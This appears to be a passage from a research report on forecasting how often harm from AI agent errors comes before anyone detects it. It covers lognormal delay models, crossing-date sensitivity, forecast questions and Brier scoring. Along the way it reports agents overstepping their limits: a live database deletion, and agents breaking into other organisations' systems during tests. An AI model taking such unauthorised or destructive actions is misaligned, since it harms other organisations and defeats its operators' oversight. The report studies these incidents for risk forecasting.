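The method can work when the sources are different enough. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) replayed recorded agent sessions on a test system while repeatedly killing and restarting the software that collected the logs, then estimated the total number of actions, including those missing from every log. The 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs, but in only ten when Theodoro used the activity logs without a record of the system's final state. The final state helped because it didn't depend on the software that was losing log entries.

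Theodoro also simulated cases where the method fails. In one, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before, so an analyst would have had no warning.

For agent incidents, an equivalent of the final-state record would be a list that doesn't depend on journalists. Companies that host databases could count requests to restore deleted data, and insurers could count claims. Trout and colleagues propose a shared insurance database that would combine public incidents with private ones from policyholders. Comparing this database with the news-based collections would be far more informative than comparing those collections with each other. Analysts should estimate deletions and silent errors separately because they aren't equally likely to be reported. *Probabilistic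 Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) takes this approach to deaths at sea, estimating unreported incidents and the resulting deaths separately for each group.

### Incidents that nobody ever detects

None of these methods can estimate how many incidents will never be detected. Suppose one company has 100 incidents and eventually detects them all, while another has 100 matching incidents that it also detects, plus 100 more that it never does. Their records would be identical, with the same delays, trends and overlap between any two databases.

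Companies can partly correct for missed incidents by testing their reviewers and auditing agents' work. If staff plant 20 harmless errors in that work and reviewers find 12, the reviewers probably catch about 60% of errors of that kind. A thorough audit of randomly chosen runs would also find some real errors that nobody had noticed. But planted errors include only the kinds that staff thought of, and auditors can miss the same errors as everyone else.

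Leaving out undetected incidents always makes the late-detection share too low, because serious harm that nobody ever notices is late by definition. Suppose a dataset contains 100 harmful incidents, 40 of them detected late. If another 25 were never detected, the true share is 65 out of 125, or 52%. If another 100 were never detected, it is 70%. A forecast based on detected incidents should therefore treat its late-detection share as a minimum, even after correcting for every delay, and show how the result changes with the assumed number of undetected incidents.

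## Building and testing the forecast

Corrected incident records give only a spread of detection delays and a spread of times to harm. To forecast the late-detection share, an analyst needs to model how often the time to harm is shorter than the detection delay. The simplest model has four inputs and takes a few lines of arithmetic, but its result depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured well.

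### From delays to a late-detection share

Detection delays and times to harm range from seconds to months. Times like these are often roughly lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve (the normal distribution). A lognormal curve fit the reporting delays that Abraham and colleagues studied, but too few agent incidents have usable times to test whether it fits those times too.

The model's four inputs are:

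- median D, the detection delay that half of incidents exceed
- median H, the time to harm that half of incidents exceed
- s_D, the standard deviation of the logarithm of D
- s_H, the standard deviation of the logarithm of H

If D and H are independent, the share of incidents in which harm comes first is:

late-detection share = Φ( ln(median D ÷ median H) ÷ √(s_D² + s_H²) )

ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x, so Φ(0) is 50%. The top of the fraction measures how far apart the medians are, and the bottom measures how much individual incidents vary.

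Suppose the median detection delay is 4 hours, the median time to harm is 1 hour, s_D is 1.5 and s_H is 2.0. All four numbers are invented. With these standard deviations, about two-thirds of detection delays fall between 54 minutes and 18 hours, and about two-thirds of times to harm fall between 8 minutes and 7.4 hours. Then:

ln(4 ÷ 1) = 1.39

√(1.5² + 2.0²) = 2.5

late-detection share = Φ(1.39 ÷ 2.5) = 71%

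The next table changes the medians and the number of incidents but keeps the same standard deviations.

| Invented scenario | Median D | Median H | Late-detection share | Incidents | Late-detected incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 hours | 1 hour | 71% | 100 | 71 |
| Harm gets faster | 4 hours | 15 minutes | 87% | 100 | 87 |
| Detection speeds up too, and use grows | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 50% | 400 | 200 |

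In the last row, the company detects incidents 16 times as fast as it did at the start, and the share it detects late has fallen from 71% to 50%. But the total number of incidents has quadrupled, so the number detected late has still almost tripled.

The standard deviations matter as much as the medians. Halving both raises the share from 71% to 87%, as does cutting the median time to harm to 15 minutes. The standard deviations are also harder to estimate, because they depend on the shortest and longest times, which public records are most likely to miss.

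For incidents that people stopped in time, the record shows only a lower limit on the time to harm. Statistical methods for waiting times can fit a lognormal curve to data that include these limits. Dropping these incidents makes the estimated median time to harm too short and the estimated late-detection share too high.

### Why a crossing date is fragile

A headline forecast might give the date when the median time to harm falls below the median detection delay. If time to harm halves at a steady rate and the detection delay stays the same, the wait is:

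months until the medians cross = halving time in months × log₂(median H ÷ median D)

Suppose the median time to harm starts at 24 hours and halves every four months, while the median detection delay stays at 4 hours. Time to harm must fall by a factor of 6 to match the detection delay, which takes 2.58 halvings, so the medians cross after 10.3 months. These inputs are invented, and the table shows how much the result depends on them.

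| Halving time of H | H starts at 12 hours | H starts at 24 hours | H starts at 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.8 months | 7.8 months | 10.8 months |
| 4 months | 6.3 months | 10.3 months | 14.3 months |
| 12 months | 19 months | 31 months | 43 months |

Estimates of how soon agent action time and detection time will cross range from under five months to more than three and a half years. If detection also improves, with the delay halving every six months, the 10.3-month estimate rises to 31 months. If both times halve at the same rate, they never cross.

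None of these halving times comes from data on harm. The four-month halving time is close to recent estimates of how fast METR's task time horizon doubles, but that horizon doesn't measure time to harm.

The late-detection share rises gradually, without a jump at the crossing date. With the standard deviations from the first example, it is 24% at the start, 33% after four months, 44% after eight and 55% after twelve. A company that waited for the crossing before acting would already have had many late-detected incidents. For a company that used an 80% share as its threshold, the same inputs would give a date of 22.5 months.

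### Kinds of incident that have already crossed

For some agent errors, the crossing has already happened. PocketOS lost its database nine seconds after the deletion command, and its founder took up to ten minutes to find out. Deletion commands could destroy a database in seconds long before agents existed, but people now let agents send them. It is therefore meaningless to date this crossing by assuming that time to harm had been halving every four months, which would put it about two years before the incident, in spring 2024.

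| Kind of incident | Time to harm | Time to detect | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a live database (PocketOS) | 9 seconds from the command | Up to 10 minutes | Yes |
| Breaking into another company during a test (Hugging Face) | 76.5 hours | 12 to 13 days, for OpenAI | Yes |
| Wrong refunds reaching $10,000, with weekly checks (invented) | 50 hours | 84 hours on average | Yes |
| Wrong refunds reaching $10,000, with daily checks (invented) | 50 hours | 12 hours on average | No |

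In the two refund rows, the same agent makes the same mistake, and only the checking schedule differs. Two companies using identical software could therefore cross the threshold years apart.

A single forecast date for all agents would mostly reflect the mix of incidents. Suppose harm comes before detection in 95% of deletions and 30% of slow errors. The combined share passes 50% once deletions make up 31% of incidents, even if neither kind has become faster or harder to detect. A useful forecast gives a separate share for each kind of incident and estimates how common each kind is likely to be.

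### Testing the assumptions

Independence is the weakest assumption. A missing database takes a website down, so very fast harm often leads to fast detection, while a slow corruption of records may stay hidden for weeks. To allow for this, the analyst replaces the bottom of the fraction with:

√(s_D² + s_H² − 2 × r × s_D × s_H)

where r is the correlation between the logarithms of the two times. A positive correlation pushes the share further from 50%, in whichever direction it already lies.

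Harm and detection can also be linked more strongly than a correlation captures. If people notice an incident only because of the damage, harm always comes first, however quickly they react. The founder of DataTalks.Club found his site down within minutes of the deletion, but reacting faster could not have let him detect the incident before the damage.

The table applies these changes to the first invented example.

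| Change to the model | Late-detection share |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| Correlation of −0.5 | 68% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 78% |
| People notice half of the incidents only because of the harm | 86% |
| Each median could be three times too high or too low | 47% to 88% |

The last row gives each median an uncertainty factor of three, as Mengesha and colleagues use the term, and shows the middle 95% of results. The crossing date widens from 10.3 months to a range of 1.4 to 19 months, even if the halving time is exactly right. Mengesha and colleagues' rule of thumb is to classify a trend only if it is at least as large as the uncertainty, and a crossing forecast with these inputs would not meet this threshold.

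Small samples also make changes hard to confirm. If sources showed that harm came first in 24 of the Agent Incident Registry's 34 harmful accidents, the share would be 71%, with a 95% interval of 54% to 83%. If the share rose to 87% in the next 34, the 16-point increase would be smaller than its margin of error, about 19 points.

Even those intervals are too narrow if the incidents aren't independent. Kumar and colleagues calculated that 24% of their main group of records involved real harm, with an interval of 20% to 29%. When they accounted for similarities among records from the same website, the interval widened to 15% to 38%.

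Adding older incidents increases the sample but makes it less relevant. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers can't follow their usual practice of offering limited cover and expanding it as loss data build up, because agents change too quickly for old data to remain predictive. They recommend testing a company's current agents instead. For this forecast, a company could plant errors and measure how long its staff take to find them. This would give a current detection delay for that company only.

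### After a shock

Organisations also react to incidents, which a steady trend doesn't account for. Scientific American reports that after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI added monitoring that evaluates an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of each step alone. In the crossing example, if a reform like this cut the median detection delay from four hours to one, the crossing would come two halving periods later, at 18.3 months instead of 10.3.

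A shock also changes the record of earlier incidents. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs after the breach became public and found three in which Claude had reached the open internet and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. These late discoveries have long detection delays, so a forecaster who fits a trend through that period could conclude that detection is getting worse.

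It is unclear how long the extra vigilance lasts. In Abraham and colleagues' driverless-car data, incidents jumped after a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 and a fatal Uber crash in 2018, then returned to their earlier level within six to twelve months. They attribute the decline to the industry's exposure to regulators, lawsuits and bad publicity. But the data come from news reports, which barely matched official collision counts, so the decline may only reflect less news coverage.

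Driverless cars also belong to a few companies that regulators can contact. Abraham and colleagues contrast this with deepfakes, whose tools spread to anonymous users before anyone could recall them. Agents are somewhere in between. OpenAI can change how it monitors its own agents within days, but it can't control someone running an openly available model at home.

### Forecasts of software flaws

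Sidhu and colleagues note that incident forecasting is established in epidemiology, aviation, cybersecurity and shipping but still new in AI safety. The cybersecurity forecasts predict the number of new entries in CVE, the standard public list of software vulnerabilities. They are a good comparison because that number, like the number of entries in an incident database, depends on who is looking.

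The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) publishes a forecast each year. It predicted between 41,000 and 50,000 new entries for 2025, and the actual number was near the top of that range, according to DIGIT. Its forecast for 2024 was too low by more than 6,000.

FIRST's median forecast for 2026 was 59,427 CVEs, with a 90% interval of 30,012 to 117,673 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026). In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026), jgamblin raised a separate forecast for the year by 50%, from 43,757 in February to 65,632. jgamblin assumed that the current pattern of publication would continue, and warned that the total could be much lower if certain sources slowed down.

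One of those sources was a campaign to add a backlog of flaws to the list. The count apparently rose at least partly because contributors were recording more flaws, and a forecast based on past counts could not have accounted for that change.

FIRST's interval is wide enough to allow for such changes, with an upper limit almost four times its lower one. Its forecasters had years of data and tens of thousands of cases a year. Anyone forecasting agent incidents has a much shorter record and far fewer cases, and reporting could change just as suddenly, so a narrow interval would be hard to justify.

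Expert judgement can account for things that past counts leave out, such as a planned product launch. Some evidence suggests that experts predict AI capabilities well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts with results on five tests related to AI research and finds that the median forecast was mostly accurate. However, agent incidents lack the fixed rules and regular schedule of test scores, and forecasts of them have a much weaker record.

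### Existing forecasts of agent incidents

People began forecasting harm from agents soon after the first popular ones appeared. In May and June 2023, 43 people on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, answered *When will an agentized LLM system like Auto GPT be first reported* (2023). The question asked for the date of the first report that someone had used a system like Auto-GPT, an early agent built on a language model, to do significant harm. The median answer was May 2024, with a 75% chance of such a report by mid-January 2025. The question was still unresolved in mid-2025, which suggests that the forecasters expected clear-cut harm too soon.

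Forecasters made the opposite mistake about break-ins, expecting them too late. In July 2025, the median answer to Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems outside its designated environment?* (2025) was July 2028, with only a 25% chance before the end of January 2027. By November 2025, the median had moved four months later. The Hugging Face breach, which appears to fit the description, happened in July 2026. Only 14 people had answered by July 2025 and 16 by November, so the forecast reflects the views of very few people.

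Forecasters did expect a break-in eventually. In April 2025, the question *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* stood at 88% on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, with a deadline at the end of 2032. Forecasters were therefore wrong mainly about the timing, which is also what a crossing date is used to predict.

Several yes-or-no questions with short deadlines have resolved as forecasters expected:

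- In December 2024, the crowd answering Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) gave a 5% chance of such a report by the end of that year. The question resolved no.
- dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, asked whether people would widely blame such a disaster on an AI cyberattack by the end of 2024. The crowd gave this a 1% chance, and it also resolved no.
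- The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked about attacks disrupting critical infrastructure in G20 countries. Its final crowd forecast was 4%, and no qualifying attack happened.

The first of these had only three weeks left to run when people made their forecasts, so 5% took little skill.

Two Manifold markets on AI accidents in 2026 show how unreliable small crowds can be. In April, *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?*, which had only seven traders, put the chance of a loss above $1 billion, or similarly severe damage, at 21%. In May, *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* put the chance of an incident that does more than $100 million of damage at 25%. These prices are hard to reconcile, because almost any accident that met the first description would also meet the second, and losses of $100 million should be much more common than losses of $1 billion.

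Other forecasts predict totals. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) extends the OECD monitor's monthly counts to 2030. Those counts grew from about 20 a month in 2018 to a peak of 844 in early 2024. The paper's worst case is more than 2,500 incidents and hazards a month by 2030, its average case is about 1,000, and its best case is fewer than today. It gives no probabilities for the three cases, so almost any outcome would be consistent with the forecast. The counts also cover all kinds of AI and depend on media coverage.

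Gartner (2026) predicts that 25% of companies' generative AI applications will have at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from 9% in 2025. Checking this would require incident logs from a representative sample of companies. Forrester's *Predictions 2026* forecasts that an agent will cause a public breach and that employees will lose their jobs over it. The breach is easy to check, but the dismissals are harder because companies seldom announce why someone left.

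None of these forecasts covers how long organisations take to notice an agent's error, so they can't show whether anyone is good at predicting the gap.

### Two questions that could be resolved

A good forecast question is specific enough that people who predicted different outcomes can later agree on what happened. Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026) is a useful example. It asked how many healthcare incidents and hazards the OECD's monitor would show for February to May 2026, named the filter to use on the chart, and gave the totals for the same months of 2024 (59) and 2025 (103). If the total rose by the same proportion again, it would reach 180 in 2026. On the day the question opened, the crowd gave only a 2% chance to a total of 165 or more, and a 72.5% chance to a total between 105 and 134.

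The chart's weakness is that its counts come from media reports, so the answer to a question based on them depends partly on what journalists choose to cover. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* finds that some themes take up a growing share of coverage while others fade or come and go.

Forecast questions also need to specify which date counts. The OECD's entry *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) is dated 28 July, 17 days after the agents got into Hugging Face. A question about break-ins before 20 July would resolve differently depending on whether it used the date of the entry or the date of the break-in.

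The question's wording should be final before anyone forecasts. A trader in Manifold's $1 billion market asked whether a bug written by a coding agent would count, and the market's creator then added a rule excluding code that a human had approved. The rule was sensible, but it changed what earlier traders had bet on.

The following two questions concern the late-detection share and the number of known accidents.

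| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Among harmful agent accidents that begin in 2027, will serious harm come before detection in at least 80%? | Will the number of harmful agent accidents in the Agent Incident Registry at least double? |
| Data source | The registry and the AI Incident Database, with two people coding the order of events from each entry's sources | The registry's own labels: a generative system, the agent acted, no adversary, real harm |
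| Threshold | 80% of the cases whose order is known | 68 records, compared with 34 on 5 September 2026 |
| Date | Entries public on 30 June 2028 | Entries public on 31 December 2027 |
| Void if | Fewer than 20 cases have a known order | The registry closes or changes these labels |

Question 1 resolves six months after the end of 2027 to allow time for delayed reports. The threshold is high because public records over-represent accidents that people noticed too late, and a threshold of 50% would probably be too easy to pass. If the true share were 71%, as in the invented example, and exactly 20 cases qualified, the model would give a 27% chance that at least 16 were late. A single disputed case could change the answer, so the coders should publish their reasons for each case.

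For Question 2, past growth gives a rough starting point. Booth (2026) reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. At that rate, the registry's 34 accidents would become about 58 by the end of 2027. Reaching 68 would take 69% annual growth, which is quite possible given how quickly agent use is growing. The count could also reach 68 because the curators searched harder, so the answer won't show whether agents have become more dangerous.

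### Backtesting on earlier data

These questions take more than a year to resolve, but backtesting gives an earlier indication of whether a model works. The analyst chooses a past date, fits the model using only information that was public then, forecasts the following period and compares the forecast with what happened. Repeating this for several dates shows whether one good result was luck.

A model should also beat a simple rule, such as "next year's share will be the same as this year's". With so few timed incidents, the simple rule may well be more accurate.

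The hardest part of a backtest is excluding information that became available only after the forecast's start date. Willison (2026) quotes a report that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during tests in May 2026, which Google confirmed only months later. A backtest that starts from 30 June 2026 must exclude those incidents, although any current database would list them under May. The Agent Incident Registry stores disclosure dates, so its records can be filtered this way. Some incidents from the forecast period may still be undetected or undisclosed, so nobody can finish a backtest on 2026 until well into 2027 at the earliest.

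AI forecasters make hindsight even harder to exclude. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes a backtest in which a language model slightly outperformed a human crowd on 177 Metaculus questions. The model came out ahead only after the researchers statistically adjusted its probabilities, which they did not do for the crowd. Critics pointed out that search engines sometimes misdate articles, so the model may have read about the outcomes. Anyone who uses AI to forecast incidents should therefore test it on questions that are still open.

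A good backtest can still mislead if the outcome data are biased. Abraham and colleagues looked for sudden shifts in California's official collision counts and in the AI Incident Database, which reflects news coverage. They found five in the official counts, but only two of those also appeared in the database. A model that predicted the database perfectly would have missed the other three.

### Scoring with the Brier score

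The Brier score measures how close a probability was to the outcome:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Forecasters average their scores over many questions.

The table scores four of the forecasts described above. The last one turns the Metaculus date forecast from July 2025 into a yes-or-no question.

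| Event | Forecast | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gains unauthorised access before 2025 | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| AI cyberattack causes a $1 billion infrastructure disaster before 2025 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| Attack disrupts critical infrastructure (RAND) | 4% | No | 0.0016 |
| AI gains unauthorised access by 30 January 2027 | 25% | Yes, if the Hugging Face breach counts | 0.5625 |

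The first three scores average 0.0014, close to the perfect score of 0. Adding the fourth raises the average to 0.14, a hundred times as high. Neither average is a good measure of skill. Someone who always answered "never" would have scored 0 on the first three, and events to which even an excellent forecaster gives a 25% chance should happen about one time in four.

Rare events make it especially hard to tell good forecasters from complacent ones. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 25 disasters a 4% chance and exactly one happens, which is the expected number. The forecaster's average score is 0.0384. Someone who gave all 25 a zero chance would score 0.04, which is almost as good, even though an event they had called impossible happened. Telling the two apart would take hundreds of such questions, and agent incidents don't yet provide that many. Questions with genuinely uncertain answers,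 such as whether the registry's count will double, each provide more evidence of a forecaster's skill when they resolve.
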